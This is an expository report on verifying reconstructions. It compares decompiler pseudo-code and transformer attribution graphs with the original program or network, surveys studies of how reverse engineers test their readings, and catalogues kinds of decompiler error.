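# Checking decompiled code and attribution graphs against the original program or network

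## What is being reconstructed, and why is the result only a hypothesis?

Reverse engineering means working out how a finished artefact operates when its design documents are missing or private. Software analysts do this with compiled programs, most often malware or commercial products whose vendors don't publish the source code. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field that studies trained neural networks in a similar way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as examining a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Compiled programs and neural networks are both nearly unreadable in their original form, because a program is a long run of bytes meant for a processor and a network is a set of matrices that may hold billions of numbers. Analysts therefore build a readable stand-in and spend much of their time reading that.

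In this report, the original is the binary or network under study, and a reconstruction is the decompiled code or attribution graph that stands in for it. A reconstruction error is any difference between what the reconstruction describes or computes and what the original does. These errors may not stand out, because a wrong line of decompiled code has the same tidy syntax as a correct one. Anything an analyst reads in a reconstruction is therefore a hypothesis until someone checks it against the original.

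### What a compiler discards and a decompiler puts back

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, with named variables, declared types, comments and loops. A compiler turns this code into machine instructions in several stages. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) lists them as preprocessing, translation into an intermediate representation (a simplified internal language), optimisation, code generation and linking. Linking joins the pieces into one executable file, the binary. Optimisation can greatly change a program's structure. Inlining, for instance, replaces calls to a function with copies of its body, so the function is no longer separate from the surrounding code in those places.

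The processor doesn't need most of what made the source readable. Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues* that compilers discard or simplify names, types, comments and control-flow constructs to make the executable smaller and faster. Many different source programs compile to the same bytes, so nobody can recover the programmer's original source from the bytes alone.

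A disassembler produces disassembly, a readable listing of the machine instructions, and mainly has to infer which bytes are instructions and which are data. A decompiler reconstructs much more and produces pseudo-code, a C-like text. Conventional decompilers such as Hex-Rays and Ghidra translate the disassembly into their own intermediate language. They then work out which blocks of instructions can follow which, trace how values move between them, infer a type for each value, and arrange the blocks into `if` statements and loops. Later stages depend on earlier ones, so a mistake about a type or a jump can spread. Neural decompilers skip most of these steps and use a trained model to translate instructions into source code. Abusabha and Hwang note that one of them, BTC, may produce inaccurate sketches that a human has to correct.

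Dramko and colleagues show a small function that fills in the fields of a record and returns nothing. Its last line of source code is `encoder->flags = flags;`. With optimisation turned off, a compiler for 64-bit Intel-style processors would turn that line and the function's exit into roughly these five instructions, shown with the matching pseudo-code in the right-hand column.

| Instruction | Effect | Pseudo-code |
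|---|---|---|
| `mov rax, [rbp-8]` | copies the first argument, a pointer, into register `rax` | `result = a1;` |
| `mov edx, [rbp-28]` | copies the fourth argument into register `edx` | (merged into the next line) |
| `mov [rax+24], edx` | writes it 24 bytes past the pointer | `*((_DWORD *)(a1 + 24)) = a4;` |
| `pop rbp` | restores a register for the calling function | (none) |
| `ret` | goes back to the calling function | `return result;` |

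The field name `flags` is lost and only the field's offset, 24, remains, which is inconvenient but not misleading. The `return result` is more serious because the programmer's function didn't return anything. By convention, functions on these processors return their result in `rax`. The compiler had used `rax` only as scratch space, but the pointer was still there when the function exited, so the decompiler treated it as a return value. The five instructions don't rule out a return value, so an analyst would have to check whether any calling function uses `rax` after the call.

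Dramko and colleagues class this as a correctness issue because the meaning differs, and they separate it from readability issues such as the lost field name. They judge decompiled code against the source code, which a malware analyst doesn't have, so the analyst must settle the question from the binary.

Software at least has a clear standard for complete success. Abusabha and Hwang describe Decompetition, a system that counts a decompilation as perfect when the recovered source compiles back to the same bytes. Such a match would establish what the program does, even if the analyst had invented the variable names. Ordinary decompiler pseudo-code has no such guarantee, and some of it is not valid C.

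### The parts of a transformer

Training produces a language model by adjusting its parameters until its predictions are good. Nobody wrote source code for it, so there are no lost names to recover, and any terms in a reconstruction come from the people and methods that produced the reconstruction.

The models in question are transformers. They take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keep a vector (a list of numbers) for every token position. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, with $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$:

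$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each step. Because every step is an addition, the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's embedding (its starting vector) and everything earlier layers have added. The model converts the last vector into logits, one score for each possible next token.

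Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, called the attention pattern, and sums transformed copies of the information at those positions, each scaled by its position's weight. Separate computations inside the head determine where the information comes from and what gets copied.

The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position by itself. In its basic form it computes

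$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $W_1$ maps the vector to a larger set of neurons, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the size of the stream. Many of the neurons are hard to interpret individually because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts.

Researchers have therefore looked for better units, usually under the name of features. A feature in this sense is a sparsely active unit, learned to stand for a direction in the network's activations, to which someone usually attaches a label such as "Michael Jordan" or "say a sport". The cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, is one way to learn features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built it at the AI company Anthropic. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer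 and imitate the output of the MLP blocks in that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ for the stream at layer $\ell$, $y^\ell$ for the true MLP output there and $\hat y^\ell$ for the imitation, the encoder and the reconstruction are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The vector $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged, which keeps most features inactive on most tokens. A feature's row in the encoder matrix is the direction that makes it active, and its columns in the decoder matrices are what it adds to each MLP output. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat y^\ell$ and $y^\ell$, summed over layers, plus a penalty on feature activity. Neither term measures whether the CLT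 responds to a *change* in its input as the MLP blocks would.

### From replacement model to attribution graph

Researchers can replace a network's MLP blocks with a trained CLT's imitations of them and leave attention unchanged. The result is called the replacement model, and one way to test it is to measure how often its most likely next token matches the original's. Ameisen and colleagues did this for a small 18-layer research model. With their largest CLT for it, which had 10 million features, the two models agreed on about 50% of prompts. The test included only prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easy cases. Other conditions made agreement easier, since the sequences were short and came from the kind of text the CLT had trained on, as Barez and colleagues point out.

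Errors compound in the replacement model, which is why half may look low next to the errors at single layers. A slightly wrong output at one layer changes the stream that enters the next encoder, and the CLT was not trained on such streams. The same CLT had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active on an average token. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable Anthropic model, had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%, with 235 active per token.

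These measurements date from March 2025, and newer figures exist mainly for small open models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports CLTs for GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 that explain about 70 to 80% of the variance in MLP outputs. Barez and colleagues, surveying the field the same year, still cite the 50% agreement figure. Compute requirements are probably a large part of why newer figures for larger models are scarce, since the number of decoder matrices in a CLT grows with the square of the number of layers.

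It is also unclear how much a low reconstruction error matters. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) distinguish it from replacement, the degree to which the whole model still behaves like the original. They compared ordinary transcoders, which imitate one MLP block each, with a cruder stand-in made of each layer's most active neurons and a trained linear correction. On Gemma 3 4B, the crude version had a much higher reconstruction error, but its output probabilities were closer to the original's. They conclude that part of what a transcoder learns lowers the error without mattering to behaviour. The linear correction was trained partly on those output probabilities, which may account for some of the crude version's lead, but the result still shows that a stand-in with lower reconstruction error can match the original's outputs less closely.

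A replacement model that is wrong half the time would be a poor basis for explaining one particular output. So for each prompt researchers fit a local replacement model, in two moves. They run the original on the prompt and record, at every layer and position, the part of the MLP output that the CLT missed:

$$e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$$

The local replacement model adds this error term back in as a constant. It also freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values the original produced, so all its activations and logits match the original's on that prompt.

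Freezing has a further purpose. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold at each feature, and between one feature and the next everything is multiplication and addition. That makes it possible to draw an attribution graph for the prompt. It has four kinds of node: active features, token embeddings, error terms and output logits. The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

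$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight between the two features. No such number sits in the network's own weight matrices, hence "virtual". Researchers compute it by following what the source feature writes, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, to the direction that the target's encoder reads:

$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell\to t}\; W_{\mathrm{enc},t}$$

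The sum runs over the layers that the source writes to before the target reads, and $J_{\ell\to t}$ is the matrix for the linear route from layer $\ell$ to the target.

A target feature's input, before thresholding, is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a source has activation 4 and virtual weight 0.5, so its edge is 2, and the target's other edges add up to 1.5. The total input is then 3.5. If the threshold is 3, the target is active, and without this source it would be inactive. This follows from arithmetic in the local replacement model, but it is only a prediction about the original network.

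Ameisen and colleagues trace how their model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from features active on "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and from there to the output. Three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters here, so the researchers treat the three as one unit, a supernode. They group features by hand, after an algorithm has pruned the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by some 20%. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it acts by changing the attention patterns. Those patterns are frozen, so the graph can show what information moved but not why attention moved it.

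Error terms also become nodes. An error node has outgoing edges, because the missing part of an MLP output affects later features, but it has no label or incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one stops there. For example, Ameisen and colleagues tried a request, written in scrambled capitals, for a password-stealing Office macro, which the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the features behind the refusal came from.

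Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts from input tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score gives each node partial credit for inputs that come from anything other than an error node. In the 2025 work, one prompt, a sentence about telephones in patent-office style, scored 0.61 and 0.80. Draye and colleagues report about 0.8 and 0.95 for their CLTs, but the networks and prompts differ, so this is weak evidence of progress. Both scores are computed from the local replacement model alone. They measure how much of its computation runs through features, so a graph could score well on both even if its features interacted in ways that the original network's internals do not.

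### Why an exact match settles so little

The graph matches the network exactly on its prompt by construction, and would do so with any CLT, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Suppose a toy MLP block multiplies its input by 3, but the transcoder has learned to add 3 instead. At an input of 2, the block gives 6 and the transcoder gives 5, so an error term of 1 is added to make them match. If the input changes to 3 and the error term stays at 1, the block gives 9 but the corrected transcoder gives 7. A transcoder that always output zero would also match at 2, with an error term of 6.

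A smaller error term would not fix this. If the transcoder had learned to add 4, its error at 2 would have been zero, but its answer at 3 would have been just as wrong. Ameisen and colleagues make the same point more generally, noting that a CLT with no error on its training data might still have learned a fundamentally different function. They call the missing property mechanistic faithfulness, the extent to which the reconstruction and the original respond alike to the same internal change. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and less accurate further away. The comparison is a little generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation has the right slope as well as the right value at that point, while the error terms guarantee only the value.

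Shabalin and Piotrowski have since measured the slopes for some transcoders and found that they are not close to the original network's. They compared the Jacobian of the MLP block in Gemma 3 4B with that of a transcoder trained to imitate it. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output shifts when each input changes slightly. On a scale where 1 means identical up to size, the alignment was about 0.3. Almost all of it came from features that closely track a single neuron of the original, and the remaining features alone reached about 0.05. A Jacobian counts every possible direction of change, including ones in which the model's activations may hardly ever move, so 0.3 may understate the match on real text. The result also applies only to single-layer transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at CLTs only briefly, and their findings suggested that cross-layer connections are less faithful.

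The design of CLTs makes their mechanism differ from the original network's. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from single-layer transcoders contains a seven-step chain in which Copenhagen features activate further Copenhagen features. The CLT collapses this chain into features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, which Ameisen and colleagues count as an advantage. They also concede that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another in the single-layer graph, that the CLT graph doesn't show this, and that the CLT is unfaithful to the original network if the network really works that way.

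A check has to establish that the claim is true of the original, so whoever runs it has to examine the original directly. For a program, analysts consult the disassembly or a debugger trace, which records the instructions that ran and the values in registers and memory during one run. For a network, researchers use an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal value while the original runs, and observe the effect.

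The check must also show that its result did not come from the reconstruction itself. An analyst who compiled the pseudo-code from the table above and saw it return the pointer would have confirmed only the decompiler's reading. The risk is subtler with a network, because the CLT that led to a claim usually also provides the direction in which to push the activations and the features used to measure the effect. A different CLT might have led to a different claim. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of single-layer transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, only about 22,000 features in a dictionary of a million had close counterparts in the other transcoder of the pair. Those features were active more often than the rest, but still made up under 14% of all feature activity.

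## How do reverse engineers test what decompiled code tells them?

Analysts pick the claims in the pseudo-code that matter for the job, test some of them against the binary, and accept the rest without checking. Most of the evidence on how they choose comes from small studies in which researchers watched analysts work or interviewed them.

*An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) is the most detailed of these studies. It cites an earlier experiment that suggests why reverse engineers have to check selectively. Participants took 39 minutes on average to answer common malware-analysis questions about snippets of fewer than 150 lines, and real programs are far longer.

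### Watching analysts repeat a job

Votipka and colleagues interviewed 16 analysts between October 2018 and January 2019. Eleven mainly looked for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit), four analysed malware and one did both. All had at least three years' experience. Each analyst chose a program they had recently reverse engineered and repeated the work on a shared screen, using the same tools and steps, including steps that had led nowhere. The interviewer, himself a reverse engineer, asked about each decision and hypothesis as it came up. Sessions lasted 70 minutes on average, while the original jobs had taken from several hours to weeks. Three analysts couldn't show their real work because it was confidential, so they used exercise programs and explained where their normal process differed.

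When analysts repeat a reverse engineering task for an interviewer, the process probably looks tidier than it did the first time, because they already know which hypotheses held up. Votipka and colleagues think this effect was small because the interviewer kept asking questions, but they accept that participants won't have recalled everything.

The work has three phases. In the overview phase, analysts try to learn roughly what the program does and which parts deserve attention. Fifteen of the 16 analysts listed the program's text strings and the system functions it calls, and seven ran it. One ran a commercial program and saw a pop-up about the limits of the free version. He then searched the disassembly for the pop-up's text, expecting to find the licence check nearby. Malware analysts often have to unpack a sample first, because its code stays compressed or encrypted until it runs.

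The next step is sub-component scanning, in which analysts skim the promising functions for what the study calls beacons, familiar patterns that suggest what a piece of code is for. A malware analyst looking at a botnet script saw the addresses of Microsoft, Google and Bing next to some network calls, and concluded that the script was testing for an internet connection. It does test for one, but the code printed in the paper also reads the date from the website's reply and returns it only if it is later than 1 January 2014. The function could be a way of getting the date from a clock that the infected computer's owner doesn't control. The analyst was reading a script, so a decompiler didn't cause any misreading, but analysts can easily make the same sort of quick inference from pseudo-code.

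Once analysts have a specific question from scanning, they test their hypothesis with small experiments, varying the program's inputs or environment.

| What analysts did in focused experimentation | Analysts, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Ran the program under chosen conditions | 13 |
| Used a debugger | 12 |
| Read code line by line | 9 |
| Used other monitoring tools, such as packet capturers | 8 |
| Rewrote a piece of code and compared its output with the program's | 8 |
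| Altered inputs by hand to see what changed | 6 |
| Patched the binary to steer it down a particular path | 5 |
| Looked for a public implementation to compare with | 5 |

These counts don't show how common each method is among reverse engineers, because the sample is small and someone who didn't mention a method in the interview may still use it. Votipka and colleagues say that a qualitative study can't show how common or effective a process is.

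Analysts take the results back into scanning, where the results change how they read the surrounding code and raise new questions. They repeat the last two phases until they have met the goal of the job, which is usually narrower than understanding the whole program. One participant, reading a short function in a card-game exercise, noticed that it filled an array with the numbers 0 to 51. He took this to be a deck of cards, decided that was all he needed to know, and went back to the calling function without reading the rest.

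### From the listing to the debugger

A debugger lets an analyst pause a running program at a chosen instruction, called a breakpoint, and look at the registers and memory at that moment. Analysts choose breakpoints by reading the code. *Unmasking the Shadows* (2024) describes this as the common two-step process for binaries. The analyst first studies the code to find interesting instructions and memory locations, then uses them in a debugger to look for malicious behaviour or to confirm conclusions from the reading.

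One of the vulnerability analysts in the Votipka study followed a program's arguments through the code and thought it needed two input files with a particular string in the first line to reach a possibly vulnerable passage. She ran the program in a debugger with that input, traced the execution and examined memory at the passage. This tested her reading of the code, because the program might never have reached the passage if she had misread the conditions. The run could show only that the strings were sufficient, and showing that they were necessary would take another run without them.

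Patching needs a little more care, because the analyst is then watching a modified copy of the program. One malware analyst had a sample that checked whether it was running in a debugger, and he changed the check so that it always returned false. That let him watch the rest of the program, but what he saw applies to the original only if the patch changed nothing else that mattered.

### How individual analysts settled a question

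Running the program isn't always the best test. Another vulnerability analyst wanted to know whether a program could read memory it had never written to. The program set aside memory for a variable `x`, called the function `id_alloc`, and then read `x`. If some path through `id_alloc` skipped the write to `x`, the read would return whatever was already in that memory.

He followed each of the four routes backwards from the end of the function, stopping if he found a write to `x`. Two routes wrote to `x`. The other two didn't, but both returned −1, which makes the calling function exit. The program could never reach the read without first writing to `x`, so his hypothesis was false.

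He did this by reading, which Votipka and colleagues count as scanning. Reading suited this question better than running the program, because his claim covered every route and a run follows only one. But the argument only works if the listing shows every route. If he had relied on pseudo-code from which the decompiler had dropped a branch, he could have ruled out a real vulnerability.

The participant who worked on both malware and vulnerabilities had recognised an encryption function in some malware as probably Blowfish, a published algorithm. He downloaded an open-source implementation and compared its structure with the function's. Then he ran both programs on a file of zeros to find out whether the malware used real Blowfish or a modified version.

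If the algorithm is the same, the two outputs should be identical when the key and settings are the same. Blowfish mixes each block of data thoroughly with values derived from the key, so changing one of its built-in constants would almost certainly change the output, even for zeros. A match would therefore be strong evidence that the algorithm is the same, but weaker evidence about any special case outside the cipher, such as different treatment for large files. One of the two outputs comes from the malware itself, so a decompiler error couldn't produce a match. The eight analysts who rewrote code from their own understanding of what it should do also tested their predictions against the original program's results.

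### Trusting a decompiler that is sometimes wrong

Analysts can't check every passage this way, so they have to recognize which ones need it. One vulnerability analyst said he spent most of his time in the Hex-Rays decompiler. Some of his friends objected that Hex-Rays can be wrong and disassembly can't. (Disassembly can be wrong too, though a disassembler has much less to infer.) He largely accepted their point, but replied that Hex-Rays is "only wrong in specific ways".

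He relies on a sense of what programmers normally write. He described many occasions when the pseudo-code seemed to show an infinite loop where there couldn't be one. He attributed this to a bug in the decompiler, because people rarely write anything that odd. An analyst can then switch to the disassembly to see where the jump at the end of the loop goes. Five participants described using a less exact view for speed and returning to a more exact one to verify results. Experts in EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) reported being similarly wary of language models, whose output they often had to double-check or discard.

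This seems a sensible way to work, but it only catches errors that look strange. The spurious `return result` described earlier looks normal, since many functions return a pointer they were given. The method is also less reliable for malware, because its developers may write odd code on purpose to slow down readers.

### Hypotheses, and the code that experts skip

*Eliciting a Sensemaking Process from Verbal Protocols of Reverse Engineers* (Bryant, Mills and colleagues, 2012) describes reverse engineering as a loop. The researchers recorded four people thinking aloud while working out how a practice program called Angler validates serial numbers. The participants had a disassembler and a debugger but no decompiled code. The researchers sorted each remark into one of seven activities: setting a goal, planning, carrying out the plan, noticing information, interpreting it, updating knowledge,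 and forming a hypothesis. They then calculated how often each activity followed each of the others.

Hypotheses typically led to new goals. One participant guessed that a system function called `GetDialogItem` creates a handle (a reference) to part of the open dialog box, and started another round of the loop to verify it. Participants who had no hypothesis got stuck and went back to exploring the code without a particular question. The evidence is thin. The published loop comes from two people, because the researchers lost one participant's recording and another participant couldn't make sense of the program. Bryant (2012), in *Understanding How Reverse Engineers Make Sense of Programs from Assembly Language Representations*, combined this study with a case study and expert interviews to build a broader theory. Votipka and colleagues summarise his model as analysts drawing hypotheses from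 experience and repeatedly trying to confirm or refute them, and say their own results agree with it.

If analysts work this way, they deliberately test a wrong line of pseudo-code only when one of them asks a question about it. They may also find the error by chance while testing something else.

Experienced analysts also leave a fair amount of code unread. In *RE-Mind* (2022), Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues measured this by recording 33 experts and 39 novices as they solved two reverse-engineering puzzles on a website. The site divided the disassembly into basic blocks, which are stretches of instructions that run straight through without a jump. It blurred every block except the one under the mouse, so the researchers could see what each person was reading and for how long.

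| Across both puzzles | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks never opened, out of 155 (median) | 24 | 6 |
| Blocks dismissed after one look of under two seconds | about 22% | 7% |
| Total visits to blocks, including returns (average) | 1,368 | 4,326 |

Mantovani and colleagues used solution time, along with self-reported experience, to decide who counted as an expert, so the experts were faster partly by definition. The code they skipped is more informative than their speed. Only 94 of the 155 blocks lay on the path to a solution, and everyone in these figures solved both puzzles, so the experts lost nothing by ignoring code that looked irrelevant. However, these were small programs without obfuscation, and the researchers had added useless code for people to ignore. Malware authors have more reason to hide something important in code that looks irrelevant.

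The website was deliberately built without a decompiler or debugger, so the study can't show how people check pseudo-code. It does suggest being careful about falling back on disassembly, because experts will probably skim the listing too, even though it may be nearly free of errors.

### Malware analysts often run the program first

Votipka and colleagues found that analysts generally start by reading a program and end by running it. Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021) found a different order when they interviewed 21 malware specialists from 18 companies for *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*. Most began either by running the malware sample or by taking a limited look at things like its strings. They usually ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does to files, settings and the network. Some read the code closely only later. The researchers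 identified five common workflows, all of which include running the sample.

The two studies don't really contradict each other, since only five of Votipka's 16 participants worked on malware, while many of Yong Wong's had to get through a queue of samples and needed a quick description of what each one did. One of these participants said he first runs a sample in a virtual machine. If it doesn't behave as expected, he runs it on a physical computer in case it detected the virtual machine. He unpacks and disassembles it only if that fails too.

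These analysts therefore often have a record of runtime behaviour before they form a hypothesis from pseudo-code. Suppose the pseudo-code seems to show a function that copies the malware into a system folder. If the sandbox recorded exactly that, the reading is very likely right. A missing record is much weaker evidence that the malware can't do it. The run may have ended too soon, since 15 of the 21 participants ran samples for under five minutes. Some malware also does nothing unless the computer has the right language or time zone, and some fetches its later stages from a server that may have gone offline.

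Sandbox records can also include activity that the malware did not cause. One participant warned that people often mistake the ordinary activity of Windows or Adobe software for the malware's, so he thinks an analyst first needs a good idea of the baseline.

When running a sample doesn't show what it does, analysts alternate between reading its code and running it. Sixteen participants used techniques such as debugging and patching to get past evasion checks, and many used static analysis to find out what the sample was checking for. This gives analysts a fairly good test of how they've read the code. If the code appears to require a certain time zone, the analyst can set the computer to that zone and run the sample again. If the sample then does what the pseudo-code led them to expect, they have predicted its behavior correctly.

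Getting this to work is still laborious. *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice*, a further interview study from 2024 by Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues, reported that barriers still kept well-researched countermeasures to evasion from reaching practitioners.

### When analysts skip the run

Some programs are awkward to run. One of Votipka's participants was studying the firmware of a cheap camera, which depended on how the device shared its memory. He thought he could probably run it with an emulator, software that imitates the device's hardware, but setting one up would take a while, so he kept using the disassembler instead.

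Another participant found switching between static and dynamic tools daunting and preferred to stay in the environment he had already set up. His reluctance is understandable, since 14 of the 16 participants had to carry information such as instructions or memory values between the two kinds of tool by hand. Four kept both open side by side to make this easier. One of them stepped through a program in the debugger while following the disassembly in the next window, so he could look up a register's value whenever reading the code didn't answer his question.

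The main alternative to running the program is to read the code line by line and keep track of the program's state mentally or on paper. Nobody in the study did this for more than 50 lines. Two participants also worked out which values would get the program past a particular condition. When there were too many possibilities to handle by hand, they gave the conditions to a solver such as Z3, which searches for values that satisfy all of them. A solver avoids the mistakes people make when they get tired or lose their place, but it can't detect errors in conditions copied from faulty pseudo-code.

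The camera analyst and the one who avoided switching both skipped the runtime check because of the effort, and neither said he skipped it because he was especially sure of his reading. Claims that never get a runtime check may therefore be no more reliable than those that do.

### How many errors does this practice catch?

None of these studies shows how often reverse engineers miss errors in decompiled code. Votipka and colleagues recorded what analysts did but didn't count the errors in the pseudo-code they read. Bryant's and Mantovani's participants had no decompiler, and Yong Wong and colleagues relied on what people told them about their work. The Hex-Rays user's confidence isn't much help either, because he can only remember the errors he caught, such as the impossible loops.

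*Decomperson* (Burk, Pagani and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to an objective measure of how well a reverse engineer understands a function. It notes that no metric for this exists and proposes exact recompilation, which means writing source code that compiles to the same instructions as the original. The Decompetition contest used this standard in November 2020, when competitors had 24 hours to write source code for 23 binaries. After each attempt, usually within two seconds, they saw which instructions still differed from the original's. More than 150 people took part and produced over 300 perfect matches.

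People can evidently reach this standard, but the contest system already used the right compiler and settings, and a malware analyst doesn't have that help. Working analysts also don't usually report their findings as source code that compiles, which would take a lot of effort for a function they only need to understand in outline. The scores measure how close a competitor's final code came to the original, not how many decompiler errors the competitor spotted along the way.

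Asking readers which output they prefer wouldn't be a sufficient test. *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel et al., 2025) found that participants preferred decompiled code with machine-generated annotations, but the usual machine-learning scores for such annotations didn't correlate with how much they improved comprehension.

A direct measurement would need programs whose source code the researchers have and the analysts don't. The researchers could list the decompiler's errors in advance, let the analysts work with their usual tools, and count how many of those errors appear in the final reports.

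## Which decompiler errors does each check catch?

Nobody has counted the errors that working analysts miss, but researchers have counted errors in the pseudo-code. The tool D-Helix builds one model of what a function computes from the binary and another from the recompiled pseudo-code, then compares them. It found 4,515 incorrect functions among roughly 93,000, or about one in twenty. *DeCompCert* (2026) attributes these to two decompilers, Ghidra and angr. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) attributes them to Ghidra alone and reports that the work also exposed 17 previously unknown decompiler bugs.

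An analyst can't tell from a total like this which check to run. Dramko and colleagues decompiled 25 functions with four tools, compared the results with the source code, and sorted the errors by type.

| Errors in 25 functions | Hex-Rays | Ghidra | retdec | angr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions that don't match the source in meaning | 9 | 2 | 28 | 52 |
| Of these, surplus arguments in a function call | 2 | 0 | 3 | 21 |
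| Return value added to a function that had none | 11 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| Return value missing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The sample is too small to rank the four tools confidently, and all of them have changed since, but it does show that they fail in different ways. For example, Ghidra never invented a return value, apparently because it drops any return value that no calling function uses. That rule is sometimes wrong, since a function may return a value that the rest of the program ignores.

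### Code that disappears after a call

Some functions never return to their caller. The C function `exit`, for example, ends the program, so a compiler can put anything after a call to it, including data. Disassemblers and decompilers therefore try to identify such functions and stop following a path when it reaches a call to one. In *SoK*, Pang, Yu and colleagues (2020) read the source code of nine open-source disassembly tools to see how they do this. The tools start from a list of known library functions and infer the rest. The 2019 version of Ghidra checked the bytes after each call to an undecided function. If those bytes looked wrong after at least three calls, for example because they ran into data, Ghidra marked the function as non-returning.

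If a decompiler wrongly concludes that a logging function never returns, every function that calls it will appear to end at that call, even if the original program goes on to do something else. The pseudo-code will look like an ordinary error exit.

The missing instructions are still in the binary, but the disassembly may not display them as instructions, because the disassembler and the decompiler often rely on the same conclusion about whether the call returns. An analyst may see only unexplained bytes between the call and the next function. The analyst can check in seconds by stepping over the call in a debugger and seeing whether execution comes back, but only in a run where the program makes the call.

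An analyst can find code that only the decompiler left out, because it is still in the binary. *FidelityGPT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) is therefore too pessimistic about this error when it describes missing code as often intractable without the source, even for experts. The paper compares pseudo-code with source code, so it also counts code that the compiler removed. That code is gone from the binary, but an analyst who wants to know what the binary does doesn't need it.

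Tools also make the opposite mistake and decode whatever follows a call that never returns. Pang and colleagues found that this caused 65.4% of the instructions Ghidra wrongly listed. Spurious instructions often look odd, so this mistake is probably less dangerous than omitting real instructions, which leaves a reader nothing to notice.

### A length check that isn't there

A processor register doesn't record whether its bits represent a signed or an unsigned number. A decompiler can infer this only from the instructions the compiler chose, and it can get it wrong.

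In *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested decompilers on a function that takes five signed integers and returns the position of the first one that isn't greater than zero. angr produced a clean chain of `if` statements but declared all five integers unsigned. If the first integer is −5, the original function stops there, but angr's version reads the same bits as 4,294,967,291 and moves on to the second integer. Ghidra's version was correct but harder to read, with one branch written as `return (0 < e) + 4`. Liu and colleagues exposed angr's error by running the recompiled code on negative numbers, since it would have returned the right answer every time if they had tested only zero and positive numbers.

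The following constructed example shows how the same error could hide a vulnerability. A program receives a packet and copies it into a 64-byte buffer. The decompiler has declared `len` as a 32-bit unsigned integer:

```c
if (len >= 64)
    return -1;
memcpy(buf, packet, len);
```

This looks safe. The decompiler might have inferred the type from `memcpy`, the standard C copying function, which takes an unsigned length. The disassembly, without the instructions that set up the two pointers, is:

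```
cmp     esi, 64      ; compare the length with 64
jge     reject       ; jump if greater or equal (signed)
movsxd  rdx, esi     ; widen the length to 64 bits, keeping its sign
call    memcpy
```

The important instruction is `jge`, which is used for signed comparisons. Its unsigned counterpart is `jae`. An analyst who knows the difference needs no further check, because the comparison is signed for every possible length.

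To confirm it in a debugger, the analyst sets a breakpoint at `jge` and sends a packet whose length field is 0xFFFFFFF0, which is 4,294,967,280 as an unsigned number and −16 as a signed one. The `cmp` instruction subtracts 64 and records facts about the result in single-bit flags. The result is −80, so the sign flag is 1 and the overflow flag is 0. `jge` jumps only when those two flags are equal, so execution continues to the copy. `jae` would have jumped to the rejection, because it jumps when the carry flag is 0, as it is here.

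| Length field | Unsigned value | Signed value | According to the pseudo-code | In the binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0x00000014 | 20 | 20 | copies | copies |
| 0x00000064 | 100 | 100 | rejects | rejects |
| 0xFFFFFFF0 | 4,294,967,280 | −16 | rejects | copies |

`memcpy` reads the widened length as an unsigned 64-bit number, about 18 quintillion, and writes far beyond the buffer. The pseudo-code shows a sound length check where the binary has a memory-corruption bug.

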